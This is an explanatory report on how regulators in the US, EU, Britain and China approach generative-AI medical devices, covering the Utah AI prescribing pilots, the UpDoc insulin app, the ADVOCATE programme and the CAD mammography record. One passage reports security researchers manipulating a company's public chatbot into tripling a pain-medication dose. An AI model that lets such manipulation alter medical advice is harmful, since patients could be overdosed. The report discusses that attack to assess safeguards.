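On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page paper with 26 questions for the public. The agency says on its page for the paper that it "does not represent draft or final guidance" and does not communicate what evidence the FDA will expect in future applications. The FDA also leaves open whether it would need new powers from Congress.

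Binding or even semi-official rules for generative AI devices may be a long way off. The law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA published a discussion paper on other medical AI in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the main guidance took years more. In the meantime, the agency's decisions on individual products showed companies what it wanted.

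The FDA starts from the premise that nobody can test every question a user might ask a generative tool, or every answer it might give. Medical boards can't test doctors on everything either, so they examine them on a sample of what they need to know and then supervise them in practice. The FDA applies this idea to AI under the name "competency", and cites proposals to license AI somewhat as states license doctors.

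#### Two axes of risk

The first axis is how far a function directs or takes action. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists four levels: giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting with full autonomy. The second axis is how bad the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong answer, from limited to severe.

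Innolitics recounts the FDA's examples of software with different levels of risk. A cardiovascular risk score provides information without telling anyone what to do. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk. Advice on whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, or how to adjust a long-acting insulin dose, carries much more, even though the software still only gives advice. Among tools that act alone, one that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat ranks lower in risk than one that starts the orders for a clot-dissolving drug after a stroke.

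Neither axis separates diagnosis from treatment. The advice about chest pain recommends no treatment, yet it ranks above the hydrocortisone example. A diagnosis alone often ranks low on the first axis because someone else decides what to do about it, but it ranks higher when the software urges the user to act. The FDA says that adding "talk to your doctor" to such an instruction does not make it less directive.

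Lenz compares the two axes with the standard way of assessing medical devices, which multiplies the probability of harm by its severity. The comparison works if the first axis measures how likely a mistake is to go uncaught. Suppose that a tool gives wrong answers for 10 of 100 patients. All 10 receive care based on a wrong answer if the tool acts alone, but only 5 do if a doctor catches half of the mistakes. The experiments with doctors suggest that the share they catch can be low.

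The FDA would also judge a conversation with a diagnostic chatbot by where it could realistically lead, because a chat that begins with general information can end with instructions. It would count unnecessary alarm as a harm, so a chatbot could not earn a good safety score by sending everyone to the emergency department.

Covington notes that the FDA doesn't say which tests it would expect for each part of the grid, or how the grid relates to Classes I to III. The paper also doesn't settle which generative tools are devices.

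#### Benchmarks first, then clinical confirmation

The FDA proposes that companies begin with benchmarks, which are large sets of tests that involve no patients. It proposes ten elements, and each company would use the ones that suit its product. Three concern safety, such as recognising an emergency and admitting uncertainty. Four concern clinical skill, such as asking good follow-up questions and not settling on a diagnosis too early. Two concern consistency across repeated runs and across groups of patients, and the last covers tools that carry out several steps by themselves. Companies would have to test the finished product rather than the LLM inside it.

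Benchmarks have the same weaknesses as the case sets that researchers use. The FDA acknowledges that public benchmarks may have leaked into a model's training data or become too easy, or may not represent real patients. It therefore proposes a second stage, clinical confirmation, with five kinds of study ordered by increasing rigour and patient exposure.

| Study | What happens | A comparable study already done |
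|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | The tool works on records of past patients | o1 on 76 emergency patients |
| Shadow deployment | The tool runs during live care with its output hidden (a silent trial) | The Toronto kidney tool |
| Standardised patients | Trained actors consult the tool | Google's early tests of AMIE |
| Clinician adjudication | Clinicians judge the tool's output on real cases | The ratings of AMIE's plans in Boston |
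| Prospective study | Researchers enrol patients and follow a plan fixed in advance, sometimes with randomisation | The IDx-DR study; AI Consult in Kenya |

A company would not have to complete every item on the list. The FDA says that confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", and the grid would determine how much of the list applied to a product. The list also mixes study designs with scoring methods, since clinicians can adjudicate the output of a silent trial. The Boston study of AMIE combined three of the five items: prospective enrolment, hidden output and ratings by clinicians.

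Only the last kind can show whether patients do better, and only if there is a comparison group and the researchers measure health. A generative tool could in principle do very well on the first four and still be of little help to the doctors who use it, as GPT-4 was in Goh's first trial.

For open-ended questions with no single correct answer, the FDA suggests comparing the tool either with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with a "median clinician". The median is the fairer test of whether the tool improves on current care, while the panel gives a better idea of how many mistakes patients would face. At triage in the emergency study, for example, o1 would have beaten a median drawn from doctors like the two it was compared with, but it still missed a third of the diagnoses.

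The FDA would allow an LLM to grade the answers if the LLM were as independent of the company and the model's developer as a human expert should be. This addresses a reviewer's objection to MIRA's judge. Lenz expects the hardest problem to be deciding how many patients to study, and the FDA has put that question to the public too.

#### Less evidence before sale in return for monitoring

The most contested passage raises the possibility of accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" if companies monitor their products more closely after sale. The companies could repeat the benchmarks periodically, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

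Innolitics argues strongly for this trade. A study before sale tests one version of a product on one group of patients, often months before launch, and a small company may run out of money before the study finishes. Monitoring can find failures that no earlier study would have predicted, including failures caused when an outside supplier updates the LLM. Innolitics is paid by companies that want authorisation, but its argument about updates is a good one, because even a large trial of one model gives little evidence about the model that replaces it.

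The drawback is that failures can affect patients before anyone discovers them. Monitoring can also be slow to detect rare, serious mistakes. Suppose a tool holds 10,000 conversations a month and gives dangerous advice in 1 of every 200, or about 50 a month. If clinicians review 100 random conversations, there is a 61% chance that they see none of the dangerous ones. Reviewers could do better by selecting conversations about chest pain or severe headache, but only if they know in advance which topics are likely to produce dangerous advice.

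Diagnostic tools are also difficult to monitor because checking a diagnosis requires establishing the true one, and the tool may already have influenced the record, as Epic's sepsis alerts could. Monitoring is therefore good for detecting that a product has changed, but it doesn't reliably show how accurate the product was at the start.

It is uncertain whether the FDA would make the trade. It has said that data collected after a new device goes on sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Some of the post-sale controls might also need new legislation.

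The paper also suggests that outside developers who supply LLMs to device makers could voluntarily give the FDA confidential information on how they trained a model and where it fails in health care. Device makers could then refer to that information in their own applications. The FDA asks what would persuade developers to take part, since they have little incentive to disclose anything.

#### What commenters said

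The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports more than 500 comments containing competing advice.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) contains the most detailed objections from business. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and LLM developers, supports using the two axes to think about risk and decide how much evidence a product needs, but opposes letting them become a new de facto classification system. It complains that the line between giving information and directing action is unclear, so two companies might place similar products differently, and it asks for worked examples. It also fears that requirements that rise sharply at a boundary would encourage companies to design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

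The Chamber objects in particular to treating software as riskier just because patients use it. It argues that a tool that prepares a patient for a later appointment differs from one that recommends changing a medicine immediately. AMIE in Boston is the first kind of tool. But the FDA is cautious because patients cannot easily check the output, and that reason still applies when an appointment follows.

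The Chamber also rejects the word "competency", because it suggests a general ability like a human doctor's. It prefers that companies prove performance on named tasks, such as gathering information or recognising when to escalate. Testing each task separately would expose a tool that takes a good history but recommends poor treatment. But people can ask a chatbot about anything, so this approach works best when the software reliably refuses requests outside the tested tasks. The FDA's benchmarks include a test of whether it does.

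Groups that represent doctors and hospitals were more concerned with who is responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that these groups want developers to bear responsibility for safety and performance because developers are best placed to evaluate the tools. The American Medical Association called for oversight proportional to risk. The same parties had already disagreed about monitoring in response to an earlier FDA request. Patients wanted stronger reporting after sale, while device companies wanted the FDA to keep to its existing rules, according to Healthcare Dive.

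Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers doubt the FDA has authority over software that does a doctor's work. States traditionally decide who may practise medicine, and a few have begun pilots in which AI prescribes. As tools make more decisions on their own, it becomes harder to tell whether the FDA should authorise them as products or states should license them as practitioners.

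### The European Union

Under Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions "with diagnosis or therapeutic purposes" starts in Class IIa, whether it is used for diagnosis or treatment. It moves up to Class IIb if a decision based on it could cause serious deterioration in a patient's health or lead to surgery, and to Class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

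European guidance connects this rule to a table that an international group of regulators drew up in 2014. The table ranks information from software at three levels of importance. The top level covers information used to treat or diagnose, the second covers information that drives a patient's care, and the third covers information that only informs it.

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Prof. Valmed has a CE mark, whereas a similar text-only tool might reach American doctors without review. A notified body, which is an independent certifying organisation, must assess any product in Class IIa or above. The maker must submit a clinical evaluation, which may draw on existing studies, but Class III devices normally need a new clinical investigation. A CE mark doesn't guarantee that doctors can read the evidence, as Antonissen and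 colleagues found with imaging products.

EU rules come closest to drawing a line between diagnosis and treatment for devices that do both. Under Rule 22, a device that delivers treatment goes into Class III, the strictest class, if its built-in diagnosis largely determines what it does to the patient. The regulation's examples are automated defibrillators and closed-loop systems, which act on their own diagnosis without a person in between.

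The EU's AI Act will add duties for most of these products. It treats AI as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, which includes nearly all diagnostic software from Class IIa upwards. It requires measures such as human oversight, record-keeping and checks on training data, but not randomised trials. Under the original Act, these duties would apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028. A month later it proposed to relax the medical device rules, including Rule 11, and to exempt medical devices from the direct application of most of the Act's high-risk duties.

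### Britain

Britain still uses regulations modelled on the EU's older, looser directives. Their definition of a device covers diagnosis, monitoring and treatment. Much software falls in Class I, where the maker itself declares that the product meets the rules. Software that provides a diagnosis directly can fall in Class IIa, which requires an outside assessment, while software that only suggests a treatment often stays in Class I. The rules can be stricter about diagnosis than about treatment advice because they were written for machines that deliver treatment rather than programs that recommend it.

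Britain's regulator, the MHRA, plans to move more software into higher risk classes and to recognise some devices that trusted foreign regulators have authorised. It also runs AI Airlock, a scheme in which companies and officials work out how to test products that don't fit the rules well. In September 2025 the government set up a national commission to recommend a new framework for AI in health care. Like the American paper, British plans focus on risk and monitoring after sale, and do not require a tool to succeed at diagnosis before it is tested on treatment.

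### China

China's device regulator also puts advice on diagnosis and treatment in the same group. Under its 2021 principles for classifying medical AI, software built on a method without an established safety record goes into Class III, the highest, if it helps doctors make decisions. Examples of such help in the principles include identifying a lesion and guiding the use of medicines. Software that only processes data for a doctor can go into Class II.

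The health ministry, which regulates care rather than products, sets a firmer limit. Its 2022 rules for online medicine forbid AI to replace the doctor in diagnosis or treatment, and specifically ban prescriptions generated automatically by AI. The doctor who sees the patient has to write the prescription. Software may suggest both a disease and a drug to that doctor, so the rules restrict who makes the decision but do not set a standard for how accurate the suggestions must be.

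## Treatment tools that reached patients first

Utah is testing the kind of AI prescribing that China bans. Since January 2026 one company's software has handled prescription renewals there, and since October another company's has written new prescriptions. Doctors are due to check less as each pilot goes on. The FDA has cleared an app that tells patients how much insulin to take. The agency has not yet authorised any AI that diagnoses patients across medicine, so these treatment tools reached patients before a general diagnostic tool, the reverse of the order researchers usually follow.

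### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Doctronic, a telehealth company, runs the renewal pilot under a 12-month agreement with Utah, which promises not to enforce its licensing rules against the software. Patients keep the right to sue. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label or pill bottle, and the software looks for a more recent prescription in a national database. It then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and whether the drug is working. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not change a dose or start a new drug.

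The agreement lists 192 drugs, including statins, antidepressants, contraceptive pills, laxatives and vitamin E. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic left out injections. But the list includes apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can kill someone who has had a heart attack since a doctor first prescribed it.

For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each renewal after it has gone to the pharmacy. Physicians then check 5–10% of renewals each month. These patient totals are for all the drugs combined. Even if each of the first 250 patients renewed two prescriptions, physicians would see fewer than three renewals per drug on average, and probably far fewer for an uncommon drug like flecainide. The most dangerous drugs on the list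 could easily reach the second stage with hardly any testing.

#### Evidence before the launch

Doctronic supported its application with a study, co-written by its two founders, of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company's AI gave the same leading diagnosis as the clinician in 81% of cases and a matching treatment plan in 99.2%. The AI and the clinician disagreed on the diagnosis in 95 cases but on the plan in only 4, so in at least 91 cases their plans matched despite different diagnoses. Many minor illnesses get the same treatment, but the study may also have used a loose definition of a match.

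The study is weak evidence for renewals because treating a new sore throat is a different task from deciding whether someone who has taken a blood pressure drug for two years needs a kidney test before a renewal. The 99.2% figure is probably the source of a state spokesperson's statement, in Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), that the AI's prescription recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases.

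#### The first five months

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the first stage. Of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a physician. Physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. For the rest, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and at least one of the two approved the renewal 97% of the time.

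The 97% agreement rate is biased upward, because a second opinion sought only after a disagreement can raise the rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they worked from the information the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, a reviewer might not have known to ask either. Utah has since started an independent evaluation. The state's slides for the licensing board, *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other, and that one drug has been removed from the list. The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that Doctronic has also sent the state its own case-by-case analyses, in which no reported incident ranked above "minor-to-moderate risk".

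Physicians thought 31% of the AI's referrals, or about 9 in every 100 requests, were overly cautious. Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more requests, but the state says it is in no hurry. Approving more would spare patients some waiting but would probably also let through more renewals that a doctor would have questioned.

#### The licensing board's objections

In April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, and complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. The agreement was signed in October 2025, more than two months before the launch, so the state had time to tell the board.

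The state refused the next day. Its reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. This is a good answer for the first stage, but the board was also worried about what would happen once physicians stopped reviewing every renewal. The state and the board have since formed a joint working group.

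Security researchers had also tricked the system behind the pilot into tripling a patient's dose of pain medication, according to Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026). They did this through Doctronic's public chatbot, which lacks some of the pilot's safeguards. The pilot's ban on changing doses should block that attack, as long as something other than the language model enforces it.

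### New prescriptions for acne

The second pilot, run by Nolla Health, began on 5 October 2026 and covers mild to moderate acne in adults. Patients pay $4.99 a month, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. The software then produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. It can prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, and it refers anyone who may need something else to a clinician.

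ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a program in which physician supervision loosens over three stages. In the first stage, two physicians independently approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second, covering up to 500 patients, the software issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the final stage, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or a referral. The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so the final stage cannot begin before late December.

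To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written permission from the state. Doctronic's agreement lists similar measures but sets no pass marks. Against Nolla's 95% mark, Doctronic would fail if only the first reviewer's opinion counted (91%) but pass if either reviewer's approval was enough (97%). The result therefore depends on how agreement is counted as well as on the pass mark.

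The pilot's two safety targets can expose poor prescribing fairly quickly, but they can't establish that serious reactions are rare. If physicians would endorse only 90% of the software's prescriptions, it would have about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of the first 100. But if 1 patient in 100 had a serious reaction, there would be a 37% chance of seeing none in the first 100. Evidence that such harms are unlikely has to come from decades of experience with the drugs themselves.

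In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the company had tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand. It is hard to judge the software from that number without knowing the error rate or how the cases were chosen. The software has to decide from photographs whether the patient has acne at all, which makes Nolla the clearest exception to the idea that treatment tools start from a doctor's diagnosis. Rosacea can look like acne, and some acne creams irritate it.

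Utah seems to have learned from the earlier dispute. The state involved members of the licensing board in planning this pilot, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. But Utah can waive only its own rules. The federal exemption for decision support doesn't cover software that advises patients, so neither agreement settles whether these tools also need FDA authorisation.

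### The insulin app with a language model inside

UpDoc, an app that adjusts insulin doses between appointments for adults with type 2 diabetes, received FDA clearance on 23 December 2025. The right dose differs between patients, so doctors often start low and raise it in small steps, and a patient may wait months for the next appointment.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes how the app adjusts a patient's insulin dose. A clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood sugar targets and the rule for changing the dose. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, or the app collects readings from a glucose meter. The software applies the clinician's rule and tells the patient how much insulin to take. The dosing logic is deterministic, so the same readings always produce the same dose.

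The summary describes a "Conversation Service" that works alongside a separate "Clinical Service", but it never mentions a language model. The claim that the app uses LLMs comes from the company. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company announced in June 2026 that it had the first cleared medical software with "patient-facing" LLMs. Steptoe, another law firm, confirms that the LLM handles only the conversation.

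This largely resolves the contradiction with the government spokesperson's statement that no authorised device used generative AI. The FDA has cleared a product that contains an LLM, if the company's description is right, but it reviewed the product as a drug dose calculator and has not authorised an LLM to make a medical decision. The statement is true of the part that chooses the dose but misleading about the whole product.

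Using a formula instead of the LLM to set the dose removes most of the danger, but a misheard reading can still lead to the wrong dose. Suppose a doctor's rule adds two units of insulin when the average of three morning readings is above 130. A patient says "one-sixteen, one twenty-two, one-twenty", which averages 119, so the dose should stay the same. If the software transcribes the first reading as "one-sixty", the average becomes 134 and the dose goes up, even though the formula worked correctly. The doctor's maximum dose limits the damage, and reading the numbers back to the patient would too.

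No clinical study supported the clearance, and the FDA's summary lists "Not applicable" under that heading. UpDoc qualified because it resembled an older insulin program, d-Nav. The company also supplied software tests and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks safely. According to IntuitionLabs, the founders had earlier led a trial of insulin adjustment at Stanford, published in 2023, but the FDA's summary doesn't cite it. This is little evidence for an insulin program, given that an overdose of insulin can kill. The clearance is easier to defend because a doctor sets the rule and the limits, but the company didn't have to show that patients' blood sugar improved.

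The FDA also approved some changes in advance. UpDoc can add languages, insulins and meal-based doses without a new application, as long as the dosing stays deterministic and passes the agreed tests.

### ADVOCATE's much wider task

The US government is also paying for a far more ambitious treatment tool. ADVOCATE, announced in January 2026, is a programme of the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds high-risk medical research. The programme aims to build an FDA-authorised AI agent for heart patients. The agent would connect to patients' records, book appointments, advise on diet and exercise, and write and change prescriptions, according to the American Hospital Association (2026). BenefitsPRO (2026) adds that it would determine whether a patient is in heart failure, as a cardiologist might over the phone.

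The work has three parts: the patient-facing agent, a second AI that supervises it, and a plan for introducing both in hospitals. ARPA-H has since chosen the teams. Granted AI, a company that helps applicants find grants, says the schedule is 39 months, including FDA authorisation. Even if that period began with the January announcement, it would run to April 2029.

The teams don't yet know exactly what evidence they will need, because the FDA has not settled how to assess generative AI. Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents* says ARPA-H hopes to set a precedent. UpDoc could cite an older dose calculator, but an agent that judges a heart patient's condition and then changes the medicine has no obvious predecessor, so it will probably need its own clinical data.

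ADVOCATE would remove a clinician's chance to catch a mistake between diagnosis and treatment. If the agent mistakes pneumonia for fluid retention in a breathless patient, it might increase the dose of a diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed fluid, and damage the patient's kidneys. The supervising AI is meant to catch such errors, but it will catch fewer if it makes the same mistakes as the agent, for instance because both rely on similar models or on the same incomplete record.

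### Why narrow treatment could go first

Doctronic and UpDoc start after a clinician has done the most open-ended part of the work. A program that looks for the cause of a patient's tiredness has to consider hundreds of diseases. Doctronic's program chooses between renewing one known drug and asking a physician, and UpDoc's applies a rule the doctor has written down. Developers can test these few decisions much more thoroughly, and a physician can judge each one quickly.

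A refusal also does relatively little harm when a physician can take over. If Doctronic's AI can't determine what a patient's new dizziness means, it can refer the case. A diagnostic chatbot can refer people too, but it is of little use if it sends every tired patient to a doctor.

Many mistakes are also easy to notice and undo. A patient can stop using an acne cream that burns, and a diabetic patient's next readings may show that the insulin dose is too high. But this isn't true of everything these tools handle. A patient can have a stroke after a gap in apixaban or a fatal bleed while taking it, so neither renewing the prescription nor refusing to renew it is a safe default. Severe low blood sugar can also kill a patient before anyone looks at the next reading.

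Another reason these tools came first is that they were easier to authorise. Utah is short of doctors, refills take up a lot of their time, and the state has an office that can suspend state rules. Doctronic described refills as a lower-risk starting point that deserved lighter regulation. The tools' early arrival is therefore not itself evidence that they are safe.

### When the original diagnosis is wrong

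A tool that relies on an earlier diagnosis will repeat any mistake in it. The licensing board warned that patients could stay on outdated or suboptimal treatment "for months or years". Suppose a doctor prescribed omeprazole for heartburn, but the pain comes from an early stomach cancer. The drug may still ease the symptoms. When the software asks whether the medicine is working, the patient truthfully says yes, and that answer counts in favour of renewing it.

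Doctronic's procedure includes checking what the drug is for, but this doesn't confirm that the patient has that condition. Agreement with physicians wouldn't reveal a wrong diagnosis either, because the reviewers start from the same diagnosis. UpDoc has a similar weakness because it relies on the clinician to have identified the type of diabetes correctly. It is not for people with type 1, but doctors sometimes mistake a slowly developing form of type 1 in adults for type 2.

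How much harm this does depends on how many wrong diagnoses a doctor would catch at ordinary refills. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 patients are taking a drug for the wrong diagnosis, and a doctor spots one in ten of the remaining mistakes at each 90-day renewal. After four renewals, the doctor has found about 17. If the software finds none, those 17 people stay on the wrong treatment. But if the doctor would have approved the refill without speaking to the patient, using the software does no additional harm, and its questions might even reveal a few errors. Doctronic says clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact.

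Access to medical records would help, since they may contain the test results behind the diagnosis. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether to require this access, and the state later listed better record access among its improvements to the pilot. Patients also have to see a clinician after a limited number of renewals. For this objection, the time between visits matters more than the AI's accuracy, because the clinician may reconsider the diagnosis at the visit.

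### Judging risk without the labels

Tools with the same label can carry very different risks.

| Tool | Label | Range of decisions | If it is wrong | Who stands between output and patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LumineticsCore | Diagnosis | One eye disease | Sight loss may be permanent | Clinic staff, but no eye specialist |
| AMIE in Boston | Diagnosis | Almost any new complaint | The clinician can correct it at the visit | A clinician |
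| Doctronic | Treatment | Renew or refer | Anything from nothing to a stroke | A physician at first, later a pharmacist |
| UpDoc | Treatment | Insulin doses within a doctor's limits | Low blood sugar, sometimes severe | Nobody for each dose, though a doctor sets the rule |
| Nolla | Both | Acne treatments for the skin | Usually irritation | Two physicians at first |
| ADVOCATE (planned) | Both | Much of heart care | Possibly death | A second AI |

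Breadth, reversibility and autonomy explain these differences better than the labels "diagnosis" and "treatment" do. An acne prescription is treatment, but it is probably less dangerous than an unsupervised chatbot's reassurance that chest pain is only indigestion. ADVOCATE looks riskiest because it makes a wide range of decisions with serious consequences and little human review. The FDA's proposed axes cover autonomy and the severity of a mistake but leave out breadth, which determines how much of a tool's behaviour anyone can test in advance.

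This argument is still untested, because nobody has compared rates of harm across such tools, and the Utah pilots are too small and too new to provide those rates. The number of users also matters. A renewal tool that seriously harmed 1 patient in 10,000 would probably look harmless in a pilot of 1,250 patients, but it would harm about 100 people if a million used it. A narrow treatment tool is also safe only if the diagnosis it starts from is right, so a regulator that ignored the labels would still need to ask who made that diagnosis and when a clinician last checked it.

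## Whether a trial should be required before deployment

For many diagnostic tools, regulators already ask for evidence of accuracy. People disagree about whether regulators or the hospitals that buy the tools should also demand a randomised trial showing that patients do better, or at least no worse, before a tool goes into routine use. The argument for demanding a trial has four premises.

1. Accuracy does not reliably predict whether patients will benefit.
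2. A tool that nobody has shown to help can harm a great many people.
3. Good evidence is harder to get once a tool is in routine use.
4. A trial prevents more harm than the delay causes.

The conclusion follows almost immediately from the fourth premise, and the other three are mainly reasons to believe the fourth. The fourth is also the hardest to establish, because it compares two harms that nobody can measure in advance.

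### Does accuracy predict benefit?

Mammography offers a long test of the first premise. In 1998 the FDA approved computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. Early studies had measured how well it marked cancers on selected mammograms. American radiologists used it for less than 5% of screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, raised its payment for CAD in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists used it for 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

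The first large evaluation of computer-aided detection (CAD) for mammography came out in 2007, nine years after the software was approved. Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and his colleagues compared results at 43 American facilities, seven of which had installed it. At those seven facilities, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% and biopsies rose by about a fifth, while the number of cancers found hardly changed. Health Imaging's *Study questions value of CAD for mammography* quotes Fenton as regretting that the software had spread "so widely before we are certain of its benefits".

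Other researchers disagreed. AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* describes a 2008 study in which a single radiologist caught more cancers with CAD and called back only slightly more women. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (Gilbert, Astley and colleagues, 2008) reports a randomised trial of 31,057 women that compared one reader using CAD with two readers without it. But most American practices could not afford a second reader, so they needed to know whether one reader did better with CAD than without it.

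*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed that question with 625,625 mammograms read by 271 radiologists between 2003 and 2009. Cancer registries showed which women were diagnosed with breast cancer within a year.

| | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Specificity | 91.6% | 91.4% |
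| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Cancers still confined to the milk ducts, per 1,000 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Sensitivity of the 107 radiologists who worked both ways | 83.3% | 89.6% |

Only the last two differences were statistically significant. Radiologists using CAD found more cancers confined to the ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The result in the last row is the most worrying, but Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it comes from a subgroup. The study was also observational, so radiologists may have used CAD more often on difficult images.

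Lehman and colleagues explain how software that marks most cancers could fail to help. Even if CAD raised radiologists' sensitivity by a fifth, the most optimistic estimate, for every 1,000 women it would find about one extra cancer and make 2,000 to 4,000 false marks. The radiologist would have to dismiss nearly all of the false marks without also dismissing the mark on the extra cancer. Other research had found that radiologists were more likely to overlook a visible cancer if the software left it unmarked.

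Modern software is much better than CAD, and the Swedish trial of AI-supported screening had more encouraging results, so CAD's failure doesn't mean today's tools will fail. But accuracy on selected images still doesn't show that a tool will be beneficial in a clinic, since the Swedish researchers learned how their software performed by running a trial.

Still, the history of CAD is a strong argument only for testing a tool together with the people who will use it, and critics sometimes conclude more than that. CAD failed to make radiologists more accurate, and researchers could have discovered this by comparing radiologists' accuracy with and without it, before measuring any effect on deaths. The argument for measuring patients' health comes from other cases, such as the PET scans that correctly identified inoperable lung cancers but did not spare patients an operation.

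### What the recall study shows

The evidence for the second premise is weaker. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with the agency's recall records. Sixty of the devices, or 6.3%, accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of the 182 came within a year of clearance.

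Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). For example, if 4% of validated devices were recalled, about 10% of the others would be. The analysis adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and the type of company. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

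The link may be weaker than it appears from this figure. Among 903 AI devices authorised by August 2024, those with no information about clinical studies had a recall rate about 39% higher than those with published studies, but the range of uncertainty included no difference.

A recall is also a poor measure of harm. A company may recall a device to fix a fault that never hurt anyone, while a tool that misses cancers without anyone noticing may never be recalled. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch too early, but the reason could also be that more people use their devices and can notice a fault.

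Even taken at face value, the study supports requiring some clinical validation rather than trials in particular. Lee and colleagues counted a test on old data as validation. Devices validated that way averaged 1.9 recalls each, compared with 2.0 for devices with a prospective study and 3.4 for those with no reported validation. They still recommend either requiring prospective studies or granting clearances that expire unless the company supplies confirmatory data.

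The second premise doesn't depend on recalls, however, only on a small harm and a large number of patients. Fenton's team found a drop in specificity equal to three extra false alarms per 100 healthy women. Software that caused such a drop would produce 300,000 extra false alarms among 10 million healthy women. A useful tool's benefits also grow with the number of patients, so a large number makes the decision more important but doesn't settle whether to wait.

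### Evidence after a tool is in routine use

By the time Lehman and colleagues studied CAD, they had trouble finding doctors who worked without it. Of their 271 radiologists, 82 always used it and 82 never did. The other 107 read mammograms both ways, but half of them used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms. The patients also differed, with Asian or Pacific Islander women accounting for about a third of the mammograms read without CAD and 7% of those read with it. The researchers adjusted for this, but they couldn't be sure they had adjusted for everything. Researchers who would have liked to run Epic's sepsis alarm silently faced a similar obstacle.

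A tool is harder to withdraw once insurers pay for it. In 2015 Medicare paid about $7 per examination for CAD and many private insurers paid more than $20, for a total of over $400 million a year. Congress had mandated the Medicare coverage, so Fenton had to ask Congress to end it in *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, a commentary on the 2015 results. Fenton also argued that society should not invest broadly in new medical technology until large studies prove that it works in practice.

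Defenders of early release can point out that routine use produces far more data than any trial could. No company would have paid for a trial with 625,625 mammograms, and a rare harm may show up only in a sample that large. But a larger sample reduces only the errors due to chance. If doctors choose CAD for the harder images, the comparison with mammograms read without CAD will stay biased even after a million more are added.

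The third premise is therefore right about use that nobody planned to study, but it's less convincing if a hospital decides before launch which clinics get the tool first and records results at all of them.

### When waiting is worth it

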